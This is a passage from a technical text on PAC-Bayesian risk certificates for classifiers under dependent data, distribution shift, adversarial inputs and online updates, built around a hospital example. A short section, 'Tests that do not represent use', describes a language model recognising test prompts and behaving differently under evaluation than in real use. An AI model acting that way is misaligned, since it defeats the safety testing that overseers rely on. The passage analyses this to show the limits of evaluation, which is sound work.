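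For some dependent sequences, the bound needs no dependence constant. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011) allows each example to depend on the earlier ones, provided that each voter's expected loss on the next example is always the same, whatever the earlier losses were. The resulting bound has the same form as the i.i.d. bound, with $\ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}$ as the logarithmic term. If the condition held for the 10,000 images, the limit would be 11.8%. The proof compares the losses with independent coin tosses, so Maurer's smaller logarithmic term would also be valid and would give the original 11.5%.

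For the 0-1 loss, this condition makes each voter's errors independent across images. For example, if a voter errs with probability 10% whatever happened before, its earlier errors don't help predict its next one. The images themselves may still be related, and so may the combinations of voters that err on each image. The hospital's images fail the condition because a voter that errs on a patient's first image is more likely to err on the second.

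The theorem is more useful when the issuer controls the sampling. After each diagnosis, the hospital could choose which image to send to an expert next and weight the resulting loss by one over the probability of choosing that image. The expected weighted loss is then correct at every step. Weighted losses can exceed 1, so they need rescaling or a different version of the bound. Seldin and colleagues give a version that uses the variance.

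Other bounds in the same paper let the expected loss change over time. They limit the gap between the average observed loss and the average expected loss, where each expected loss is computed given the earlier examples. After nine images of one patient, the expected loss on the tenth is the expected loss on another image of that patient. The bound could therefore be valid for the patients in the file, but it would not certify the software for new patients.

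### Constants that nobody knows

In a time series, the dependence between examples usually fades as the time between them grows, but it never quite disappears. A dependency graph would then link every example to every other, which makes the effective sample size 1. Most bounds for such data instead contain a constant that measures how quickly the dependence fades.

Alquier and Guedj took this approach in 2018 for what they called hostile data, which includes dependent examples and losses without an upper limit. In its simplest form, their method needs only the variance of each voter's empirical risk. Let $V$ be the average of these variances under the prior. The Cauchy–Schwarz and Markov inequalities give, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every posterior,

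$$\big|\hat R_S(\rho)-R(\rho)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac V\delta\sum_h\frac{\rho(h)^2}{\pi(h)}}.$$

This assumes much less than the Seeger–Maurer bound, but $1/\delta$ now appears outside a logarithm. For the hospital, the sum is 34.5, and with 1,000 independent patients $V$ is at most 0.00025. The limit is 52%, compared with 14.9% from the average for each patient.

For a time series, $V$ also contains the covariances between examples, which are usually bounded using $\alpha$-mixing coefficients. The coefficient for a gap of $k$ steps is defined over pairs of events, one in the past and one at least $k$ steps later. It is the largest possible difference between the probability that both events happen and the product of their separate probabilities. It is zero if the past is independent of the series from $k$ steps later onward.

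These coefficients are properties of the process that generated the data, and the issuer doesn't know that process. Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, observe that earlier work dealt with this by assuming a limit on the constant. The certificate loses its justification if that assumption is wrong, and is needlessly weak if it is too cautious. An auditor should therefore treat an assumed constant as a condition of the certificate and ask what evidence supports it.

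The hospital's case is different because it knows from its records that each patient has ten images. It still has to assume that different patients are independent, but it doesn't need to know how strongly one patient's images depend on one another.

### Estimating the dependence of a Markov chain

Karagulyan and Alquier estimate the constant for Markov chains, in which the next input depends on the past only through the current input. They also assume that the chain is stationary, meaning its inputs have the same distribution at every time, and that each label depends only on its own input.

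Their constant is the pseudo-spectral gap. For a chain with finitely many inputs, let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one input to another, and let $P^*$ be the matrix for the chain run backwards. Write $\gamma(M)$ for one minus the second-largest eigenvalue of a matrix $M$. Then

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}=\max_{k\ge1}\frac{\gamma\big((P^*)^kP^k\big)}{k}.$$

The gap is 1 for independent inputs and close to 0 for a chain that rarely moves. If a chain on two inputs stays where it is with probability 0.95, the second eigenvalue of $P$ is 0.9 and the gap is $1-0.9^2=0.19$.

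For losses between 0 and 1, and any $\lambda$ between 0 and $n/10$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every posterior satisfies

$$R(\rho)\le\hat R_S(\rho)+\frac{2\lambda\left(1+\frac{1}{n\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}}\right)}{n-10\lambda}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}}.$$

Karagulyan and Alquier call $n\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ an effective sample size. It describes how the bound improves with more data, but not how tight the bound is. With 10,000 observations and a gap of 0.19, the effective sample size is 1,900. With the hospital's weights and an empirical risk of 10%, the Seeger–Maurer bound for 1,900 independent examples would be 13.5%, while the Markov bound is about 30% even with a well-chosen $\lambda$. With a gap of 1, the Markov bound is still about 18%, compared with 11.5% from the i.i.d. bound.

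A method by Wolfer and Kontorovich estimates the gap by counting the transitions in the observed sequence, building an estimate of $P$ from the counts and applying the formula above to it. With this estimate, the bound contains only numbers that the issuer can compute. However, its confidence level is $1-\delta$ minus the probability that the estimate is poor. The available upper limit on that probability depends on the true gap and on the frequency of the rarest input, which may not appear in the sample at all.

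Their simulations used chains with 4 to 100 possible inputs and gaps from almost 0 to 1, sequences of 10 to 10,000 observations, and simple threshold rules as classifiers. Because they had designed the chains, they knew the true gap and could compare the bound that used it with the one that used the estimate. The two bounds differed for short sequences, where both were vacuous, but were almost equal for longer ones, where both were informative. The estimates were worst for small gaps, and the comparison became unreliable for very small ones.

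Most of the plotted results come from a single simulated sequence per setting, and the experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. The bound includes a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for error in the estimated gap, which the experiments set to $0.1/n^{1/3}$, or about 0.005 for 10,000 observations. With 20 classifiers and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires a tolerance of at least 0.19 for a sequence of that length. Using that value would widen the margin above the empirical risk by almost a fifth. The simulations show that the gap can be estimated well, but the plotted values are not certificates.

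Estimating the gap requires further assumptions when there are infinitely many possible inputs. In one of the paper's examples, each value in a series is a fixed fraction $a$ of the previous one plus standard normal noise. The gap is $1-a^2$, and the issuer can estimate it from the average squared value. The version of the bound without unknown quantities requires $n\ge1/\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}^4$. With 10,000 observations and $\delta=0.05$, this version covers gaps of at least 0.1 but multiplies the last term of the bound by about 36.

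Karagulyan, Kasprzak and Alquier (2026), in *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains*, do not assume a specific formula for the series. They assume that each input is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and that the transition probabilities vary smoothly. They divide the input space into a grid and count transitions between its cells. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error of their estimate of the pseudo-spectral gap shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ when $d$ is 1 or 2 and like $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ when $d$ is larger. They prove that no method can do essentially better.

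Their PAC-Bayesian bound is computable from the data because it subtracts a safety margin from the estimated gap instead of using the unknown error. For one or two dimensions and $\delta=0.05$, the margin exceeds 1 until the sequence has about 34,000 observations. The gap can't exceed 1, so the limit is infinite for shorter sequences. At a million observations the margin is still 0.29. The guarantee also holds only if $\ln n$ exceeds a constant that depends on the unknown process. If that constant were 20, the issuer would need 485 million observations and could not check from the data whether the condition held. Karagulyan and colleagues therefore describe the same guarantee for confidence intervals as "essentially asymptotic".

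### Sequences that start afresh

Some processes occasionally return to a state from which they restart independently of their past. A queue does this whenever it becomes empty. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (Banerjee and Alquier, 2026) uses these restarts to divide a sequence into cycles. The observations within a cycle may depend on one another in any way, but the cycles must be i.i.d., and the issuer must be able to see where each one begins.

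This covers many Markov chains without an estimate of the gap, because each return to a chosen input starts a new cycle. It also covers processes that are not Markov chains. The effective sample size is $n/m$, where $m$ is the average length of a cycle, and Banerjee and Alquier prove that no method can improve on the resulting rate.

Their PAC-Bayesian bound contains one unknown number. For a length $u$ chosen in advance, it is

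$$\beta(u)=\mathbb E\big[\Delta\,\mathbf 1[\Delta>u]\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the length of a cycle. This measures how much of the process takes place in cycles longer than $u$. If the issuer knows that no cycle can be longer than $u$, then $\beta(u)=0$ and the whole bound is computable from the data.

The hospital can treat each patient as a cycle of ten images and set $u=10$. With $\lambda$ fixed in advance near its best value, the limit is 22.0%. Averaging over each patient's images instead gives a limit of 14.9%, so the hospital has no reason to use cycles here. The cycle bound gives each image equal weight, so it is more useful when patients have different numbers of images and the hospital wants to certify the error rate per image.

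An issuer who doesn't know the maximum cycle length may be tempted to leave out $\beta(u)$. Banerjee and Alquier show that a developer can omit the term when training a classifier, because it is the same for every posterior. They acknowledge that an interval without it loses its finite-sample coverage guarantee. The omission matters little if very long cycles are extremely rare, but if their frequency falls slowly as length increases, the missing term can be as large as the rest of the margin.

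### Nodes in a growing graph

A graph convolutional network's prediction for one node depends on neighbouring nodes by design. To classify an account in a social network, for example, it combines the account's features with those of linked accounts. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (Tang and Liu, 2025) gives a bound on the expected loss for a new node whose features and links were unknown during training.

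To account for dependence, their bound multiplies the usual complexity penalty by a measure of how strongly one node influences later ones. It also adds separate terms for how much the new node's distribution differs from those of the old nodes, for the dependence between each node and those that follow, and for how much the new node's links differ from those of a randomly chosen old node. If the added terms come to 0.3, the limit on an error rate can't fall below 30%, however many nodes the issuer has.

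Tang and Liu give conditions under which these terms become small, but no method for estimating the terms, so an issuer can't compute the bound from data alone. They also assume that a new node's links are independent of the nodes' features, which describes social networks poorly because people tend to link to others like themselves. For two-layer neural networks, they need a further condition on the links to make the bound approach the training loss as the graph grows.

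Earlier work on graph networks avoided these terms by treating the graph as fixed and only the choice of labelled nodes as random. An issuer who chooses those nodes at random knows that this assumption holds, but the certificate then covers only nodes already in the graph.

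## Checking whether the data in use match the certified data

The hospital's held-out test limits the fixed vote's risk to 5.9%, but only for patients from the same distribution as the 2,000 test patients. Suppose the hospital starts to accept samples from a second clinic. The vote is unchanged, but the new patients may differ in age or cancer rate, and their surgeons may confirm the diagnosis differently. The literature on this problem, called domain adaptation, calls the certified distribution the source ($D$) and the distribution in use the target ($D'$).

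### Three kinds of shift

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The second clinic has younger patients, but any given set of measurements is as likely to mean cancer as before.
- **Label shift.** The shares of the labels change, but the inputs within each label stay the same. The second clinic sees more cancers, but they look like the cancers in the test.
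- **Concept shift.** The probability of a label given the input changes. Pathologists might adopt a stricter definition of malignancy, so that some samples get a different label although their measurements are the same.

According to Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026, *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*), sensor replacement and seasonal changes are typical causes of covariate shift, outside interventions can cause concept shift, and the two kinds of shift often occur together.

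Label shift is the easiest to handle. Suppose 667 of the 2,000 test patients have malignant lumps, and the vote misses 60 of these cancers and raises 40 false alarms. If the hospital splits $\delta$ equally between the two error rates, it can certify a miss rate of at most 11.4% and a false-alarm rate of at most 4.1%. If half of the new clinic's patients have cancer, the limit on the overall risk is the average of the two, about 7.7%. Whatever the share of cancers, the overall limit can't exceed 11.4%. The hospital can rely on these limits only if it knows that nothing but the share of cancers has changed.

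### Two ways to transfer a limit

Other limits need no assumption about the kind of shift, only a limit on its size. Let $E$ be the set of all pairs of input and label that the vote gets wrong, so that its risk under $D$ is $D(E)$. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D,D')=\sup_A|D'(A)-D(A)|.$$

Since $E$ is one such event,

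$$R_{D'}(h)=D'(E)\le D(E)+\mathrm{TV}(D,D')=R_D(h)+\mathrm{TV}(D,D').$$

A different limit uses the density ratio $w(x,y)=D'(x,y)/D(x,y)$, which is how much more common a case is in use than in the certified population. (The ratio in the single-draw bound compared a posterior with a prior.) If every case that occurs in use could also occur in the certified population, then

$$R_{D'}(h)=\sum_{(x,y)\in E}w(x,y)\,D(x,y)\le w_{\max}\,R_D(h).$$

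For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The table applies both limits to the 5.9% certificate. The last column gives the highest possible risk, which occurs when the vote's errors fall where the shift does the most harm.

| Change in use | Adding the total variation distance | Multiplying by the largest ratio | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group grows from 10% to 20% of patients | 15.9% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
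| A group grows from 0.01% to 1% of patients | 6.9% | over 100% | 6.8% |
| 10% of patients come from an unseen population | 15.9% | infinite | 15.3% |

In the first two rows, the proportions within each group stay the same. In the last row, the other 90% of patients still come from $D$, so the risk is at most

$$0.9\times 5.9\%+0.1\times 100\%\approx 15.3\%.$$

The hospital can reduce this limit by labelling a small sample of the new patients. If the vote is wrong on 10 of 100 patients from the unseen population, its risk on that population is at most 17.6%, using half of $\delta$. The limit for the old population, which uses the other half, rises to 6.0%, and the overall limit falls from 15.3% to 7.2%.

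An issuer who knows the density ratio for each case can also weight each error by that ratio. Suppose patients over 70 made up 10% of the test and make up 20% in use, and the patients within each age group are otherwise like those in the test. Errors on older patients then get a weight of 2, and errors on younger ones get a weight of 0.89. If 30 of the vote's 100 errors were on older patients, the weighted error rate is 6.1%. Dividing the weighted losses by 2 brings them into the range from 0 to 1, so the kl form of the test bound can be applied. It gives a limit of 8.2% on the error rate in use, compared with 11.8% from the largest ratio alone.

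### Why source labels are not enough

In these examples the hospital knew the size of the shift. Usually it has labelled examples from $D$ but only unlabelled inputs from $D'$. Without further assumptions, these data can't justify any limit below 100%, because they would look the same even if every new patient's true diagnosis were the opposite of the vote's prediction.

Assuming covariate shift does little to rule out this case, even though it requires the same input to have the same label probabilities in both populations. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with an example. In a version of it, a measurement can take 1,000 evenly spaced values. All source patients have odd-numbered values and benign lumps, and all target patients have even-numbered values and malignant lumps. Each group is spread evenly over its 500 values.

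Covariate shift holds because no value occurs in both populations, so no value has two different labels. Any rule that compares the measurement with a threshold gives nearly the same results on both populations, because the shares of patients in any interval differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet a classifier that always predicts "benign" has a risk of zero on the source and 100% on the target. The total variation distance between the populations is 1, which would reveal the problem, but computing it involves every possible event, including "the value is even". With many measurements for each patient, no realistic sample is large enough to check every event.

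Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider a weaker measure of distance, which covers only the events on which two classifiers from a chosen class disagree and which an issuer can estimate from unlabelled samples. They prove that no algorithm trained without target labels is guaranteed to learn successfully under covariate shift just because this distance is small. Success isn't guaranteed either when the distance is large, even if some classifier in the class is accurate on both populations.

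They also examine reweighting the source examples to make them resemble the target inputs. Reweighting can greatly improve the classifier in one task and badly damage it in another, even when both tasks produce the same training data. The calculation for patients over 70 avoids this problem because it assumes that the age groups capture every relevant difference, an assumption that the unlabelled data could not establish.

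*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, by Ben-David and Urner, adds much stronger assumptions, including that a small class of classifiers contains a perfect one for the target. The number of examples a learner needs still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are often far easier to obtain.

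### PAC-Bayesian bounds for a new population

PAC-Bayesian work on this problem starts from the identity that links the randomised classifier's risk to the voters' expected disagreement $d$ and joint error $e$ on any population:

$$R(\rho)=\tfrac12 d(\rho)+e(\rho).$$

In the earlier example with three voters, each with a risk of 10%, $d$ was 10.5% and $e$ was 4.8%. The hospital can measure $d$ on the new clinic's patients before it has any diagnoses.

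Germain and co-workers published a first bound in 2013:

$$R_{D'}(\rho)\le R_D(\rho)+|d_{D'}(\rho)-d_D(\rho)|+\lambda(\rho).$$

The last term is the lowest risk any posterior could reach on the target, plus the disagreement between that best posterior and $\rho$ on each of the two populations. Nobody can compute it without target labels, because the best posterior is unknown. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) calls the dependence on this unknown posterior a major weakness. The bound is also loose when nothing has changed. If the hospital's weights were already optimal, the bound on a true risk of 10% would be 41%.

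Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, remove this looseness by subtracting the identity for $D$ from the identity for $D'$:

$$R_{D'}(\rho)\le R_D(\rho)+\tfrac12|d_{D'}(\rho)-d_D(\rho)|+|e_{D'}(\rho)-e_D(\rho)|.$$

When the populations are the same, the bound equals the true risk. Suppose the voters' disagreement rises from 10.5% to 12.5% at the new clinic. The bound is then 11% plus the change in joint error, which again can't be measured without labels from the new clinic. Germain and colleagues assume this change is small and ignore it when they train a classifier, but an auditor can't ignore it in a certificate, because the new clinic may have a type of tumour that all three voters miss. The voters would agree on every such patient, so these errors wouldn't raise the disagreement.

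The 2015 paper takes a different approach and replaces the target's joint error with a reweighted version of the source's:

$$R_{D'}(\rho)\le\tfrac12 d_{D'}(\rho)+\beta_q\,e_D(\rho)^{1-1/q}+\eta,\qquad \beta_q=\Big(\mathbb E_D\big[w(x,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

In the proof, the joint error on the target becomes an average over the source with weights $w$, and Hölder's inequality then separates the weights from the errors. The term $\eta$ accounts for target cases that cannot occur in the source, and it is at most their probability. As $q$ grows, $\beta_q$ approaches the largest density ratio and the exponent approaches 1.

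Suppose the share of patients over 70 doubles and the disagreement is 12.5%. The largest ratio is then 2, so the limit is $6.25\%+2\times 4.8\%\approx 15.8\%$. Multiplying the whole risk by the largest ratio would give 20%. The first limit is lower because we measure the disagreement directly on the target, so the ratio multiplies only the joint error.

A smaller $q$ helps when the ratio is very large for a few patients. If a group grows from 0.01% to 1% of patients, the largest ratio is 100 and the bound that uses it is vacuous. With $q = 2$, the factor $\beta_2$ is only about 1.4, but $e$ is replaced by its square root, so the joint error term is 31%.

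Estimating $\beta_q$ or $\eta$ generally requires target labels, because both depend on the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Under covariate shift, the ratio depends only on the inputs, so the issuer can estimate it from unlabelled data, and $\eta$ is zero if the two populations have the same possible inputs. Germain and colleagues' learning algorithm treats the ratio as a setting to tune, which is reasonable for training a classifier, but a certificate requires evidence for the value.

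These bounds are more useful for choosing weights than for certifying a finished vote. The partition bound holds for any population, so the hospital could divide 15.8% by 0.60 to get a limit of 26.3% for its vote. That figure omits the allowance for error in estimating $d_{D'}$ and $e_D$ from samples, each with a doubled KL divergence. The held-out test with the same largest ratio gives a limit of 11.8%.

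### Learning the density ratio

Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network to estimate the density ratio from source and target inputs. They require its average over the source to be 1, as it is for any true density ratio. They then reweight the source losses and compute a PAC-Bayesian bound. If $\hat w$ is the network's estimate and $\ell$ is the loss, the true target risk differs from the reweighted source risk by

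$$\mathbb E_D\big[(w-\hat w)\,\ell\big].$$

More source data can't remove the error caused by a wrong estimated ratio. The bound they tested covers only random variation in the reweighted losses, not this error. They also capped the weights at 5 because a few very large weights would otherwise dominate the average.

They tested the method on census data from pairs of US states, where the task is to predict income, and on a bank's marketing records split by date. They ran each case ten times at $\delta=0.05$ and counted how often the bound was above the classifier's error rate on target test data.

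| Source and target | Change in share of positive labels | Runs in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|
| New York to Vermont | little or none | 100% |
| Texas to Wyoming | little or none | 100% |
| California to New York | little or none | 100% |
| Florida to Alaska | 6 points | 40% |
| California to South Dakota | 14 points | 30% |
| Bank, earlier to later customers | 42 points | 0% |

Enabe and Provasi set a target of 90% for the median case before the experiment. The result was 70%, and they reported it as a failure instead of relaxing the target. At the bank, the share of positive labels rose from 8.7% to 50.6%, and the bound never held.

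They conclude that the relation between inputs and labels had changed, so covariate shift no longer held. This fits the pattern, but the share of positive labels can also change under pure covariate shift, if more people of a type with mostly positive labels appear. Errors in the estimated ratio and the cap on the weights could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the practical lesson for an auditor is that a certificate with a nominal confidence of 95% failed in most runs on three of six realistic shifts, and the unlabelled data were not used to rule those cases out.

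A second version of the bound is meant to hold simultaneously at all sample sizes above a minimum. Its median coverage was 100%, above the 90% target, partly because it is wider. On the bank data, however, it held in only 2.5% of the combinations of run and sample size.

Reweighting improved most of the classifiers. It reduced the target error by about 6% in relative terms for California to South Dakota, and by smaller amounts for three other pairs of states. For Florida to Alaska, it increased the error by 2% to 6%, depending on the version of the network. One would expect such mixed results from Ben-David and colleagues' analysis of reweighting.

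### Forecasts and human feedback

In forecasting, the data are dependent as well as shifting, and the true outcomes arrive late. Huang and colleagues combine the 2017 bound with a martingale bound, which replaces the assumption of independent examples. For losses between 0 and 1, their limit on the target risk has the form

$$\hat R_S(\rho)+\Gamma+\tfrac12|d_{D'}(\rho)-d_D(\rho)|+|e_{D'}(\rho)-e_D(\rho)|,$$

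where $\Gamma$ depends on the KL divergence and on how much the losses vary given the past. The change in joint error is still there, and Huang and colleagues state that it can't be estimated without target labels. As with the martingale bounds for the hospital's images, the result may also not extend beyond the observed sequence.

They use the formula mainly to control how a forecasting model adapts in use. The main model stays fixed, and a small correction to it changes as outcomes arrive. The training objective penalises large corrections and responds when forecasts drawn from the posterior start to disagree on new inputs. They replace the voters' disagreement with a measure of the difference between numerical forecasts, so the objective is no longer the quantity in the theorem. They report more stable and accurate forecasts for several kinds of model under both covariate and concept shift.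 These results support using the method to adapt a model, but they don't provide a certificate for its errors.

Training a language model from human feedback itself causes a shift in the data. People compare the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. As it changes, its answers become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model scores answers of a kind that was rare in its training data.

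Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error. Let $L$ be the reward model's mean squared error on answers like those in its training data, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The average predicted reward of the new answers then differs from their average true reward by at most

$$C\sqrt L,\qquad C=\sqrt{\mathbb E[w^2]}.$$

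Here $w$ is the density ratio between the new prompt–answer pairs and the compared ones, so $C$ is the same quantity as $\beta_2$. The proof reweights the errors and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the typical error $\sqrt L$ is 0.1 and $C$ is 3, the average predicted reward can be wrong by up to 0.3.

The theorem requires $C$ to be finite, but $C$ can still be very large for long answers, because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the squared ratio averages 1.05 at every token, $C$ is about 11 after 100 tokens. The bound on the reward error is then above 1, which is vacuous on this scale. Tang and colleagues point out that $L$ is usually not observable, because people report which answer they prefer, not its true reward. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but a developer would have to estimate both $C$ and $L$ to compute a certificate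 from it.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

All these limits become useless when someone chooses inputs to cause errors. If a spam filter wrongly accepts 5% of spam messages, a spammer who tries 60 different messages has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The spammer can then send that message a million times, and the filter's risk on this traffic is 100%. If the filter wrongly accepts only 0.1% of spam, the spammer needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance. The only general protection is to limit the attacker's share of the traffic. If attackers send at most 1% of the inputs, and the rest match the certified data, a certificate of 5.9% still gives an overall limit of 6.8%.

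A more restricted attacker starts from a natural input and changes it slightly, for example by altering an image in ways that people can't see. Write $\epsilon$ for the change and $b$ for its largest permitted size. The worst-case risk of a classifier $h$ is

$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le b}\mathbf 1[h(x+\epsilon)\neq y]\Big].$$

Finding the worst change is too hard to do exactly for a weighted vote. Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, therefore draw random changes from a chosen distribution. They define the averaged risk as the probability that one random change causes an error, and the averaged-max risk as the probability that at least one of $n$ random changes does. They prove that

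$$\text{averaged risk}\le\text{averaged-max risk}\le R^{\mathrm{rob}}(h).$$

An upper limit on either of the first two therefore does not limit the worst-case risk. Suppose for every patient, one in a thousand of the permitted changes causes an error. The averaged risk is 0.1%, the averaged-max risk with 100 changes is 9.5%, and the worst-case risk is 100%.

For the averaged risk, the bound has the same form as the Seeger–Maurer bound, but its logarithmic term is $\ln\frac{n_0+1}{\delta}$, where $n_0$ is the number of original examples. Drawing more changes for each example doesn't reduce this term, because changes to the same example are dependent. The proof uses Ralaivola and co-workers' method for dependent data. If random changes raise the error rate of the hospital's randomised classifier from 10% to 12%, the limit is 13.9%. Doubling this gives a limit of 27.8% for the fixed vote.

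Viallard and colleagues describe their bounds as valid for any kind of attack. Their theorem allows any distribution of changes, including one that depends on the example, as long as it is fixed before the issuer chooses the posterior. The bound can therefore cover attacks designed against an earlier vote, but not new ones that an attacker designs after studying the finished vote.

To certify the worst-case risk, the hospital needs a method that proves, for a given patient, that no permitted change alters the vote's answer. It can run this check on its 2,000 test patients and count a patient as an error if the answer is wrong or the proof fails. If 300 patients count as errors, the binomial test gives a limit of 16.4% on the worst-case risk, whatever the attacker knows about the vote. Viallard and colleagues note that such verification methods either scale poorly or rely on approximations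 that reject some safe inputs. The limit also doesn't cover changes larger than $b$.

### Tests that do not represent use

A test can also fail to represent use because the system behaves differently when it is tested. For example, if a developer tests a language model on prompts that follow a recognisable template, the model may always be able to distinguish them from real conversations. The test prompts and real conversations then never overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the density ratio is infinite. If the model gave no harmful answers in 3,000 test conversations, the binomial upper limit of 0.1% would be correct for the test prompts, but the model could still give many harmful answers in use.

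Grading a random sample of real conversations avoids this problem, because the model produced its answers before anyone chose which ones to grade. Before release, there are no real conversations to sample, so a certificate issued then depends on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in testing and in real use.

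## Re-certifying a system that is updated or changes its own data

The certificates so far cover software that does not change after the issuer tests it. Suppose the hospital wants to improve its vote every few months. It may train the new version on patients who have arrived since the last certificate, or choose it after looking at the results on the old certification data. The software's decisions may also change which patients and diagnoses the hospital sees later. Each situation needs a different fix, and one update can involve all three.

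### Yesterday's posterior as today's prior

The hospital certified a risk of at most 11.5% for its randomised classifier using 10,000 patients, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 on A, B and C. A year later it has 5,000 new patients. It may use last year's posterior as this year's prior if it computes the new bound only on these patients, because their data did not influence last year's weights. If the weights stay the same and the empirical risk is still 10%, the KL divergence is zero and the new bound is 11.8%.

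The hospital cannot use the 10,000 old patients in that calculation, because they helped to choose the prior. With last year's posterior as the prior and all 15,000 patients in the sample, the formula gives 11.0%, but that limit is not valid. To use all 15,000, the hospital has to go back to the uniform prior it recorded at the start. The KL divergence is then 3.52 and the limit is 11.2%, which is valid if both years' patients come from the same distribution.

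For 100 fixed voters, last year's posterior is therefore the worse choice of prior. Last year's posterior is much more useful as a prior for a neural network, where the divergence from a random prior can be in the thousands, while a small update moves the posterior only a few units from last year's. Recursive PAC-Bayes, the method of Wu and colleagues, can also use the older data to bound the prior's risk, provided all the data come from the same distribution.

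A retrained voter needs more care than a new set of weights. If the hospital retrains A on last year's 10,000 patients, it can certify the result only on the 5,000 new ones. If it retrains A on all 15,000, it has no patients left to certify it on. The safe order is to certify the current version on each new batch before training on that batch. A model bought from a supplier also can't be certified on patients it was trained on, so an auditor should ask whether the supplier's training data could include any of the hospital's patients.

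### Updating after every example

Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning*, apply this order to a system that can change after every example. For each example $z_i$ the issuer has a prior $P_i$, which may depend on the earlier examples but not on $z_i$ or anything later. The posterior $Q_i$ may depend on all the data. For a loss $\ell$ between 0 and $K$, and any $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$

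$$\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_i}\big[\mathbb E[\ell(h,z_i)\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}]\big]\le\sum_{i=1}^m\Big(\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_i}[\ell(h,z_i)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P_i)}{\lambda}\Big)+\frac{\lambda mK^2}{2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

The left side adds up the expected loss at each step, given everything that happened before it. The examples don't have to be independent or share a distribution.

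A short proof shows why the prior may look only backwards. Write $\Delta_i(h)$ for the expected loss of $h$ on example $i$, given the past, minus its actual loss, and consider the product

$$M_m=\prod_{i=1}^m\mathbb E_{h\sim P_i}\Big[e^{\lambda\Delta_i(h)-\lambda^2K^2/2}\Big].$$

Once the past is known, $P_i$ is a constant, so the analyst can swap the average over classifiers with the average over the next example. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, then shows that each factor has a mean of at most 1 given the past, so the product does too. Markov's inequality limits the product to $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and a change of measure at each step extends the bound from the priors to the posteriors. If $P_i$ depended on $z_i$, the swap would fail, as it did for the prior that depended on the certified data.

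This way, the proof covers every sequence of posteriors at once. Haddouche and Guedj use a different argument that covers only one sequence, and they leave the extension to all sequences as an open challenge.

They also show that if an issuer applies an ordinary bound to each of 10,000 examples separately and divides $\delta$ among them, the margin on the average loss is at least 4.9, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

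The theorem is simplest when the issuer makes each prediction with the distribution it had before the example arrived. Then $Q_i=P_i$ and every KL divergence is zero. With the best $\lambda$, the average expected loss exceeds the average observed loss by at most

$$K\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Suppose the hospital installs a new vote every month for ten months, sees 1,000 patients a month, and later learns every diagnosis. The votes are wrong about 500 of the 10,000 patients, or 5%. The margin is 2.4 percentage points, so the limit is 7.4%. The margin doesn't depend on the models' size or how they were trained. A version for single draws has the same margin, so it needs no conversion to fixed classifiers.

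However, the 7.4% bounds the average risk of the ten votes, each over the months when it was in use. If nine of them erred on 3% of patients and the tenth on 23%, the average is still 5%. The bound holds for that average, but the tenth vote's error rate is about three times the bound. The bound also doesn't cover an eleventh vote. If the patients are i.i.d., the 7.4% does limit the risk of a classifier that picks one of the ten votes at random for each new patient, but few hospitals would want to keep using the tenth vote. The hospital has to test the latest vote on its own to certify it.

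Haddouche and Guedj derived learning algorithms from their bounds and tested them on four small data sets. On both classification tasks, the versions that draw a single classifier at each step had a lower average loss than online gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model slightly after each example. Another version, with a Laplace prior, always did worse than gradient descent. Haddouche and Guedj shuffled the examples beforehand, so the experiments don't test how well the methods work when the population changes.

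*Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* (2024) adapts the theorem to a model that learns a series of tasks, each with its own distribution. Its bound also depends on the model's speed. If 100 examples arrive each second and the model can process only 40, only those 40 count towards the sample size. A slower, more elaborate update can therefore weaken the guarantee even if the model learns more from each example.

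### Looking at the certificate while data arrive

A hospital that updates its software regularly will also want to recompute its certificate as patients arrive, perhaps every week, and publish it once the limit looks good. The Seeger–Maurer bound isn't valid for this use, because it holds for a sample size chosen in advance. If the hospital checks enough times, it is likely to check at a moment when the sample is misleading.

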